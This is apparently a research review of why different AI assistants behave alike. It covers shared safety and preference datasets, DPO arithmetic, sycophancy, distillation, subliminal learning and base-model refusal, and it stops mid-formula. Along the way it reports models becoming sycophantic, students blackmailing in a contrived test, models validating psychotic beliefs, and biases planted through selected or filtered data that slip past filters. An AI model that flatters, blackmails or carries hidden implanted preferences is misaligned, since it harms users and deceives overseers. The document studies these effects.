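Some of the safety data in recent open work comes from newer collections. Olmo 3's SFT data include WildGuard, a safety dataset from 2024. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built their own aligned model because most developers do not publish how they aligned theirs. They combined UltraChat with prompts from BeaverTails, a public dataset built around harmful requests.

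The premise of shared data is largely unverified for closed models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the published documentation of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. OpenAI described its prompts, raters and quantities of data in some detail for the early InstructGPT models, but disclosed very little from GPT-4 onwards. For Gemini, Chalkidis found no figure for the volume of preference data. Anthropic is a partial exception because it published HH-RLHF. Chalkidis treats the research behind that dataset as the main documentation for the first Claude, so early Claude models and Llama 2 probably share some data. An overlap in human-labelled data is a guess for today's Claude, GPT and Gemini models, and also for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which refuse in nearly the same words.

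Outsiders may be able to recover some of the missing information. *Extracting alignment data in open models* reports that open models recited training examples when prompts began with the formatting markers that developers use to structure a chat. The paper found at least ten times as much leakage as earlier estimates when it also counted passages that differed from the originals only in trivial words. Running the same test on several model families could show where their training data overlap. The result would be a lower bound on the overlap, since a model can learn from an example it can't recite.

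### What the datasets show about refusing

The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF rewards crude refusals. Bai and colleagues think a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. The workers had always picked the worse answer, so models could learn from the data what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would look like. Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues would have preferred a model that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Other companies that rewarded harm avoidance in the same way could have ended up with stock refusals too, without using any of Anthropic's examples.

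Anthropic also tested what the harmlessness data contribute. *Constitutional AI* (2022) compares two kinds of model that went through the same reinforcement learning, one with only the helpfulness comparisons and one with both the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The models trained with both were significantly more harmless.

Hsiung and colleagues measured a similar effect in SFT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. After training on 52,000 UltraChat conversations alone, the model scored 63% for harmfulness. Adding 7,700 answers that Llama 2 Chat had given to harmful prompts lowered the score to 3%, and adding only 1,000 lowered it to about 21%. So a few thousand examples can produce most of the safety behaviour on such a test, and two developers would need to share only a small part of their data for the overlap to matter.

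The helpfulness half of HH-RLHF pushes models towards complying rather than refusing. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. In Meta's figures, for example, SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model for helpfulness, picked the less harmful answer in only 34% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. A developer who reports using "HH-RLHF" may therefore have trained a model towards refusing or towards complying, depending on the mix of the two halves.

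UltraFeedback is a poor explanation for shared refusals. Its four criteria do not include harmlessness, and Cui and colleagues warn that models trained on it may still behave badly when prompted to, because they did not deliberately include safety conversations. The dataset presumably contains some refusals, since three of the 17 models that wrote its answers are versions of Llama 2 Chat, but GPT-4 judged those refusals partly on whether they helped the user. *TuCo* likewise describes the preference data behind the Gemma version of Zephyr as focused on helpfulness. If a model trained only on UltraChat and UltraFeedback still refused harmful requests reliably, something else would have to explain it, such as the base model or the habits of the older models that wrote the answers.

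### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested Olmo 3 after every training stage on 43,960 of Zhang and colleagues' conflicts between values, and grouped the values into 265 broader ones. In each conflict, the value that Olmo's answer favoured more counted as the winner. The study used these results to score each value with the same formula that reward models use to score answers.

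The ranking of values changed somewhat in the first round of SFT, which trained Olmo to reason before answering, and much more in the second, which trained it to follow instructions. The study classifies values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" as safety-related, and attributes their rise to WildGuard and other safety data in the SFT mixture. The timing fits this explanation, although retraining Olmo without WildGuard would test it more directly. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3, *Value Drifts* (2025) also found that SFT generally establishes a model's values.

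*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the study by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports that the later fall in safety-related values under DPO was mostly a lower tendency to refuse. Olmo 2, the previous generation, changed in a similar way. In Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, it refused certain harmful requests after SFT but complied after DPO when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

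The fall in refusals seems to have been visible in the DPO data beforehand. For each pair, Sun and colleagues subtracted the model's internal activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, and measured how far the difference pointed towards each value. Averaged over the dataset, these measurements predicted the ranking of value changes before any training, with a correlation of 0.74. This is good evidence that the behaviour is present in the data, even when its curators did not intend it. Individual examples are less informative, because the effect depends on the balance across the whole dataset. When Olmo began validating a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO, the researchers found one pair that pushed strongly towards this behaviour and another that pushed against it.

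One of the study's side experiments is evidence against the idea that a shared dataset has a fixed effect. The researchers ran DPO on the SFT version of Olmo, using Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. The preferred answer in each pair is supposed to be the safer one, yet Olmo became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the preferred answers were far more harmful than what Olmo would have said by itself.

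The DPO formula shows how this can happen. Its two logarithms combine, and the loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B becomes

−log σ(β log[(π(A)/π(B)) / (π₀(A)/π₀(B))])

Only the odds of A against B matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model responds to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time, a mildly harmful answer 8% of the time and a very harmful one 2% of the time. The dataset prefers the mildly harmful answer to the very harmful one and contains no refusal. If we treat each kind of response as a single answer, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and training could raise them to 40 to 1 in either of these ways:

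| | Refusal | Mildly harmful | Very harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| After DPO, outcome A | 91.8% | 8% | 0.2% |
| After DPO, outcome B | 59% | 40% | 1% |

The loss is the same in both outcomes, although 8.2% of responses are harmful in one and 41% in the other. Training on the pair therefore does nothing specific to preserve refusals. A reward model trained on the same pair can behave differently because it also has to score refusals that the assistant produces during reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues suspect that such refusals scored very well. Anthropic's comparisons were thus associated with excessive caution in Anthropic's early models and with less caution in Olmo. The two cases differ in both starting model and method, so they do not isolate the effect of either, but they show that sharing a dataset does not guarantee similar behaviour.

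### The same recipe with different text

Developers can also share a recipe without sharing any text. In Chalkidis's survey, all six model families had the same three broad aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. He traces these aims to a framework that Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2021 and that OpenAI adopted for InstructGPT. The developers' lists of harms also overlap. Google's policies for Gemini cover harms including hate speech, harassment and instructions for making weapons, and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 mentions disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and weapons.

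If each company hires writers to produce refusals for such a list, their models will refuse many of the same requests even if no example appears in two datasets. Li and colleagues found that nearly all models refuse to help with violent crime, but that models differ widely on defamation. Shared list topics would explain part of this pattern if violence is on every company's list and defamation is on only some. But the severity of the requests predicts much the same pattern. A better test would use mild requests that appear on every list, or serious requests that appear on none.

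A common recipe cannot easily explain why models word their refusals alike, since there are many ways to decline politely. Even within the shared-data explanation, then, models may refuse the same requests for one reason and use similar wording for another.

The companies' recipes also differ, despite their common aims. OpenAI told the raters of its InstructGPT training data to put helpfulness to the user first, but told those in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately and adjusted their weights afterwards. Meta gave its raters separate guidelines for safety, under which detailed instructions for making a bomb count as unsafe however helpful they are. The *Llama 2* report also notes that SFT data from different annotation platforms and vendors led to markedly different performance.

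In the Olmo study, researchers trained one copy of the SFT model on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO pairs, and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The model's values changed only slightly with the original labels. They changed more with the swapped labels, and the values most closely tied to refusal rose. Both copies saw the same prompts and answers, so the difference came entirely from which answer was labelled as better. For preference data, then, whether developers use the same text matters less than whether their judges prefer the same answers. It was also easier to increase the caution Olmo had learned in SFT than to reverse it.

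Filtering has a similar effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo on only the safer half of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, it became safer than when they used all of it. DPO on the less safe half of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons made it less safe than DPO on all of them. Two developers could therefore both report using WildChat and still produce models that differ in safety.

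### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is a hard case for the argument. No developer sets out to teach it. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites ChatGPT as a model that became sycophantic through training on human preferences. If several companies' assistants are sycophantic, copied examples are one possible reason, but similar raters would be enough to explain it.

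The usual way of collecting preferences encourages this problem. In both Anthropic's and Meta's procedures, the person who writes the prompt also judges the two answers. If the prompt contains an opinion, the rater may have to choose between an answer that agrees with them and one that doesn't. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers with broken web links. Workers who favor answers with links without checking them may well favor answers that agree with them too.

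Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Suppose raters at one company pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. By the formula for reward models, the agreeable answer then scores higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If reinforcement learning penalizes drift from the starting model with strength β, the best solution multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in score. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that started out agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 88% of the time. If different raters at a second company, working with different prompts, pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the difference in score is 0.41 and the model ends up agreeing 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training stops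 short of the best solution, but two datasets with no examples in common can produce the same fault in this way.

The known facts about the raters make a common bias plausible but don't prove it. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Just over half lived in South-East Asia, while Anthropic's workers were all in the United States. In both groups, most people were under about 45 and had a degree. A liking for agreement may also be so widespread that any group of raters would show it.

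Sycophancy could also come from training for other values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* fine-tuned models on the parts of existing preference datasets that express particular values, and found that training on some of the 15 values could make models more sycophantic. A company that wants a warm assistant might therefore get a flattering one, even if its raters never rewarded flattery directly. Persona selection offers a natural explanation: the training data favour an obliging character, who also tends to agree with people.

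The shared-data explanation can thus still hold when developers have no text in common, provided their raters are similar. But the more broadly "the same recipe" is defined, the harder it is to find models that don't share it. If the recipe includes asking people which answer they prefer, nearly every assistant shares it. The explanation is easier to test when one company changes its training. OpenAI said that it had post-trained GPT-5 to reduce sycophancy, so if sycophancy comes from the training signal, GPT-5 should have become less like competitors whose signal stayed the same.

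### Whether the likeness would shrink without the overlap

The Olmo study also contains evidence against the premise that models would be less alike without overlapping data. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on three datasets of bad advice, about finance, medicine and sport, of the kind that produces emergent misalignment. On the model's two main directions for values, safe to unsafe and emotion to logic, all three datasets pointed essentially the same way. The resulting models also ranked values similarly. They therefore became alike even though their fine-tuning datasets did not overlap in subject or wording.

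A supporter of the shared-data explanation could reasonably reply that the datasets differ in subject, but each teaches models to give people harmful advice. If "overlap" includes examples of the same kind, the datasets overlap almost completely. On that reading, the result counts against the idea that models must share particular examples, but leaves open whether they must share a type of training.

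The measurement is also coarse. Any datasets that make a model less safe will tend to line up along the direction from safe to unsafe, and the measurement would miss finer differences between them. All three models also started from the same base model. The experiment therefore shows that different data can move one model in the same direction, but not that a Gemma or Qwen model would have moved that way too, which must be true for an explanation based on pretraining to hold.

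Hsiung and colleagues' experiments give similar evidence for ordinary safety training. They ranked 7,700 safety answers by similarity to the examples in a later fine-tuning task, then trained models on the 1,000 most similar, the 1,000 least similar or 1,000 chosen at random. The models' harmfulness scores were 21.67%, 21.33% and 21.67%, respectively. The choice of refusals made practically no difference to safety before the later fine-tuning, but Llama 2 Chat had written all of them, so the experiments didn't vary the source.

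The choice of safety examples did matter when these models were fine-tuned further on ordinary tasks. Those whose examples resembled the new task tended to lose more of their safety, and the gap in harmfulness reached 10.33 percentage points across the experiments. Models that refuse equally often can therefore still differ because of their training data, in ways that only show after further training. A test of whether less overlap in training data makes models less alike should measure them again after such training.

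Comparisons between finished models are less informative because companies differ in so many other ways, but they do limit how much similarity there is to explain. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that post-training narrows the range of a model's values and shifts them along a path that varies from model to model. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026), Claude's and Grok's value rankings were negatively correlated. Any data or recipe the two developers share has not been enough to give their assistants the same priorities.

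## Text written by other AI models, in fine-tuning and in pretraining

A language model can pick up an assistant's behaviour by training on text the assistant wrote. In distillation, a developer does this deliberately, collecting answers from an existing model and training a new one to reproduce them. It can also happen by accident, because developers pretrain base models on text from the web, where people have posted a great many conversations with ChatGPT and its competitors since late 2022. Distillation clearly fits the shared-data explanation. Accidental transfer is harder to classify, because the new model learns about the earlier assistant during pretraining, which persona selection also depends on.

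### Training on another model's answers

Distillation of chat assistants began within months of ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, another early assistant built on LLaMA, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. UltraChat, which Zephyr trained on, consists of conversations that ChatGPT generated for the dataset. More recent datasets contain text from newer models. In SFT, Olmo 3 was trained on answers written by Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, according to researchers at Google DeepMind.

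Claims of distillation are hard to check when the companies involved are closed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which contain AI-written text. If that is right, R1 could still have come to resemble ChatGPT by accident, through pretraining. Outsiders who see only the finished models cannot easily tell whether a resemblance came from deliberate distillation or from AI-written text on the web.

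The most obvious thing for a student to copy is style. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models from eight developers answer questions from a dataset that already had human answers. The models' answers were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording, though almost as varied in meaning. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how predictable each text was to the chat versions of Llama-3.1. Their measure was perplexity. If a text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, then

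perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gave every token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7. The medians were:

| Author of the text | Perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity for Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The same Llama model | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Other developers' models of similar size | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Humans | 7.04 | 5.44 |

Llama predicts text by Qwen or Gemma far better than it predicts text by people. Part of the gap comes from the settings used to generate the models' answers, which cut out unlikely words and make any model's text more predictable. The rest could come from developers copying each other, or from all of them training their models to answer in the same clear, thorough way.

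Fine-tuning on other models' answers barely changed how the smaller Llama wrote. The original model's average perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers to new questions, 1.38 on the answers of a copy trained on text from four models (one of them Llama itself), and 2.68 on the answers of a copy trained on the human answers. A developer who distils from several assistants therefore gets one that writes much like all the others.

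Student models seem to learn refusals from their teachers when the training data contain them. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, fine-tuning weakened Llama's safeguards whether humans or models had written the answers, even though the teachers were mostly assistants with safety training. The questions covered ordinary tasks such as factual queries and creative writing, so the answers presumably contained few refusals. But in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, the data included Llama 2 Chat's answers to harmful prompts, and the student became much safer. A student trained on refusals probably learns their wording too. Weaknesses may spread even without harmful prompts in the data. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that distillation on harmless data alone made models share more safety failures.

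A model's claims about its identity are the easiest thing to trace to another model whose text it learned from. If another company's assistant calls itself ChatGPT, it almost certainly learned this from ChatGPT's text, though that text may have come from the web. Values and habits are much harder to trace because they can show up in situations the training data never covered.

### Traits that survive filtering

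The obvious way to stop a student inheriting a teacher's faults is to remove the examples that show them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. To find out why, the researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT:

- negative emotion, which they scored from 0 to 10 when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong
- date confusion, meaning doubt that the year is really 2026, measured on 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026
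- blackmail, measured in a highly contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity for it

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which models wrote the answers. QwQ-32B and R1 wrote the original answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other sets. Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but largely disappeared after training on the original ones.

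The team had started with seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The table sets them against the results for these two traits.

| Why a trait might survive filtering | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| The answers carry hidden signals that work only between models with the same starting weights | Against: teacher and student had different starting weights |
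| The model learns that it is Gemini, and takes on traits that it associates with Gemini from pretraining | Against the simplest version: the three traits did not behave alike |
| The remaining answers still suggest a character who has the trait | Mild support |
| The prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on pretraining | Against: the same prompts with other answers gave another result |
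| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Against, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so any fine-tuning data would leave it in place | Against: Olmo's original answers largely removed it |

The students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also tended to behave like their teachers, so the effect crosses from one developer's models to another's. The match was loose, with students showing less date confusion but more blackmail than their teachers.

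Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. With the same Olmo data, Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's, which suggests that pretraining also contributes. So one trait of an assistant can come mainly from its teacher while another depends on its prompts and base model.

The researchers then mixed the two sets of answers. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the others was enough to produce date confusion, and the opposite mixture removed it. Swapping the answers to the 540 prompts on which either model role-played had the same effect on blackmail. But dropping these prompts had almost no effect.

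Persona selection can explain this difference. Dropping the answers that mention dates removes some of the evidence for a character who doubts the date, but the 9,000 or so remaining answers from the same teacher still support that character, while replacement answers from a different teacher are evidence against it. The shared-data explanation is that the student could simply be imitating the opposite behaviour shown in the replacement answers. The experiment fits both accounts, and Google DeepMind is unsure whether the trait survives because of the teacher's character or because of milder examples elsewhere in the data.

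The team suspects that the student blackmails because it has learned Gemini's readiness to role-play and is playing the blackmailer. Blackmail also increased when the team switched to Gemini's answers on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where at least one of the two models had refused, although these prompts made up less than 1% of the data.

These results are preliminary and come from an informal research update, but they suggest that agreement on behaviour nobody trained is weaker evidence for a common persona than it seemed. Training on a particular teacher's ordinary answers changed how often a student blackmails. If two companies distil from the same teacher, their assistants could agree on such behaviour for that reason, even if neither dataset contains an example of it.

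### Hidden signals and a shared base model

A student can also pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it between models whose pretraining had started from different random weights.

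A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same parameters, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small step d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J holds the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. How far this takes the student in the teacher's direction depends on

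dᵀ(JᵀJd) = |Jd|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so if the student moves along d at all, it moves towards the teacher. This holds whether the input is about owls or numbers. The argument does not apply to a student with a different base model, because the two networks' parameters don't correspond, so a step that makes Qwen favour owls need not do the same in Llama.

When the trait comes from an instruction, as in the owl experiment, the teacher's parameters don't change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the instruction acts like a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns this direction. For two variants of Olmo 3, each variant's direction helped predict the other's text, even the filtered numbers. Directions from a different model family did not help.

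Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that restricts how the weights can change. Feng and colleagues dispute this. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student under the tightest LoRA restriction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student free to change all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Large post-training datasets reach that size, so hidden signals could matter in practice when a developer's teacher and student share a base model.

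Later work has found some transfer between models that don't share a base model, but the effects are mostly small. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Llama named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same data named it in 57 to 80%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the most systematic test. It used small base models from the Pythia and Olmo families and varied what teacher and student had in common. For each student, it measured how much the probability of the teacher's favourite animal rose compared with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many runs ended above every control, and the median rise among those runs.

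| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same Olmo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Olmo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one Olmo | 14% | 2.5 |

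A few pairs did much better than the median. One pair of Pythia models produced a rise of 61 points despite having different starting weights and data order, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. In image-reading models, however, *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four conditions in which the student had a different base model, and none met the study's criterion for transfer.

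Part of the hidden signal can be as crude as how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and 5 to 36% in Olmo. Perhaps models pretrained on similar text learn some of the same associations between numbers and words, which would let a weak signal pass between them.

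Ordinary prose is a more serious exception. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model is instructed to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and then answers everyday requests. Filters remove every answer that seems to reveal the preference, but student models from other families still acquire it when trained on the remaining answers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports transfer between Gemma and GPT models even though the filtering models had been told what to look for.

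The filtered answers still contained traces of the bias. The same paper reports that simple methods that compare the meanings of words and sentences could recover its topic. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about 1 in 200 examples. A different filtering model rejected roughly half of a sample of the examples with these words, but only 2% of the others. At the tightest LoRA setting, students trained on new answers that had passed this stricter filter named Catholicism about half as often. The preference passed between model families at least partly because the text still expressed it, too faintly for the first filter to catch.

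A bias can even come from choosing among existing answers. In logit-linear selection, researchers take a preference dataset and score each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" would increase a model's leaning towards the preferred answer:

w = [log π(A | owl) − log π(B | owl)] − [log π(A) − log π(B)]

Here A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, and π is the model's probability with or without the owl instruction. Training on the pairs with the highest w made a small Olmo model write about owls in its stories, although nobody had written the pairs with owls in mind. Tang and colleagues cite work in which such preferences also transferred between model families. An AI judge that labels preference data, like GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, could in principle pass on its own bias in the same way, but nobody selected the UltraFeedback pairs to carry one.

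These experiments suggest that content any model can read accounts for most of the similarity that distillation creates across architectures. Training on a million lists of numbers moved Llama's answers by a few points. Training on Hsiung and colleagues' few thousand plainly worded answers to harmful prompts brought a Llama 2 model's harmfulness score close to zero. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast is large, and we don't need a hidden signal to explain why two assistants refuse with the phrase "I can't assist with that request". Hidden signals are a more plausible cause of similarity among the many open assistants that different groups have built on the same Llama or Qwen base model. Those assistants would share a base model as well as a teacher, so we would learn little about either explanation by comparing them.

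"Content any model can read" is a broad category, though. It includes the word "reverence" appearing occasionally in answers about other things, and whatever in Gemini's ordinary answers makes a student model more likely to blackmail. A search for examples of a behaviour will miss such content.

### Refusal in base models

If new models learn the assistant character from earlier assistants on the web, recent base models should already show some assistant habits. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) tested for one such habit, refusal, by giving base models harmful requests written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of these requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals already depended on whether a request was harmful.

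Kissane and colleagues also found that refusal in two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, depended on the same internal direction before and after chat training. Adding the chat model's direction in the base model made the base model refuse, and suppressing that direction made it comply. This looks like a small example of persona selection, because the base model already has the behaviour and post-training makes it more frequent.

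LLaMA 1 7B was an exception to this continuity. Meta trained it on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The difference may exist because Qwen and Gemma learned to refuse from ChatGPT transcripts, which LLaMA 1 could not have seen. But LLaMA 1 is also older and weaker, and one exception is not enough to separate these causes.

Text written before ChatGPT is enough to produce some refusals. In the comments on the post, one of its authors reported that Pythia 12B, whose corpus also predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when an opening line described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. The author warned that Pythia often wrote nonsense and that many of these refusals were "incompetent", so the 100% shouldn't be taken as evidence of a well-formed cautious character. Still, as a commenter pointed out, human assistants and officials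 turned down requests long before chatbots did, and a base model can learn from those refusals.

Not all newer base models refuse harmful requests. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Olmo 3's base model complied with them, although its pretraining text is much more recent than Pythia's. The results for the two models aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed and a base model's answers depend heavily on how the prompt presents the assistant. Still, Olmo 3's result shows that AI conversations on the web don't guarantee that a base model will refuse.

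### Pretraining text about AI

The tests of refusal compare models that differ in many ways. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining text directly, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of discussion about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

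This is the strongest evidence so far that a base model's picture of AI affects the finished assistant. It supports the part of persona selection that concerns a single model, since the model behaved the way its training documents said AI systems behave. It does less to explain why different companies' models are alike, because Tice and colleagues deliberately made the corpora differ and got models that behaved differently. For pretraining to make assistants alike, the companies' corpora must depict AI in much the same way, which again makes shared text the explanation.

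Post-training shrank the differences between Tice and colleagues' models, so two assistants could also behave alike even if their base models were quite different, as the invented models A and B did on refusals.

### When the persona comes from another assistant

Marks and colleagues mention this possibility themselves. They write that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current assistants, and that each generation may add to a concept of "AI assistant" that the next one builds on. They also think an assistant would probably mimic the emotional expressions of previous assistants if its developer didn't shape those expressions in post-training.

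Other habits clearly have human sources. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The model is unlikely to have learned the detail about clothing from text written by earlier assistants.

Even a modest number of transcripts could make base models more alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two corpora contain many passages in which someone responds to a request for help. Human helpers are careful in 5% of the human passages in the first corpus and in 15% of those in the second. In both corpora, a fifth of all such passages are ChatGPT transcripts, which are careful 90% of the time. The overall shares of careful helpers are then

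first corpus: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.22

second corpus: 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.30

Careful helpers are about 1.4 times as common in the second corpus as in the first, but would be three times as common without the ChatGPT transcripts. The transcripts supply 82% of the careful passages in the first corpus (0.18/0.22) and 60% in the second, so when post-training later favours a careful character, most of what either model has learned about such characters comes from ChatGPT.

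If most of the careful helpers in both corpora are the same chatbot, the assistants will share that chatbot's habits, including accidental ones. The premise that a persona brings the same other traits with it in every model then becomes much more plausible, but only because one company's training decisions have spread through the web.

Suppose a base model learns from ChatGPT transcripts to apologise before refusing. Its developer then fine-tunes it on polite refusals written by staff, with no text from other models, and the finished assistant apologises as ChatGPT did. Persona selection and shared data each correctly explain part of this. Post-training brought out a character learned in pretraining, which is how this model acquired the habit. The shared-data explanation covers why other models have it as well, by tracing the apology back to the examples and raters that OpenAI used.

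On a strict definition, the shared-data explanation covers only post-training, so the example would count as persona selection. That seems to give too much credit to the view that models converge because human text contains the same kinds of people. If the apology came from ChatGPT, a base model without AI conversations in its corpus might never have learned it from the same refusals. Schaffelder and Gatt note that some developers now deliberately add model-written text to pretraining, which also makes the two routes harder to separate in practice. A company can then distil a competitor's assistant into a base model before post-training begins.

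The same problem affects bad behaviour. The web contains many conversations in which users got ChatGPT to play an evil version of itself, and a base model could learn a harmful AI character from these as well as from fictional villains. If models from several families turn hostile in similar ways after narrow fine-tuning, the common source could therefore be stories about rogue machines or these ChatGPT conversations.

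## Experiments that train different base models on the same data

Finished assistants from different companies differ in both base model and training data, so comparing them cannot show which of the two determined a behaviour. Researchers can separate the two with a crossed experiment, in which they train each of several base models on each of several datasets and see which of the resulting models behave alike. If the data determine the behaviour, a Llama and a Gemma model trained on the same examples will resemble each other, but if the base model determines it, two Llama models will resemble each other even after different training.

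At least five studies have used this design or part of it. Some found that shared data made models much more alike, while others found that differences between base models lasted. The results depend largely on which behaviour the researchers measured.

### Style and opinions

Chatbots from different companies have recognisable styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in every answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so word choice makes up much of a model's style. This is compatible with the overlap Jiang and colleagues found, because two answers can be close in meaning and still use different words.

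Shared training text removes most of this difference. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraChat, the ChatGPT conversations that Zephyr also trained on. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, a classifier was 59.6% accurate at telling apart answers that one Llama model had produced under two sampling settings. By this measure, the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma differed about as much as those two sets of answers.

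In the reverse experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on answers written by Llama's chat version and another copy on answers written by Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, style depended heavily on the training text and very little on the base model.

An accuracy of 59.8% could still hide differences that matter for safety. If two models supply equal numbers of answers, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

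(1 + d) / 2

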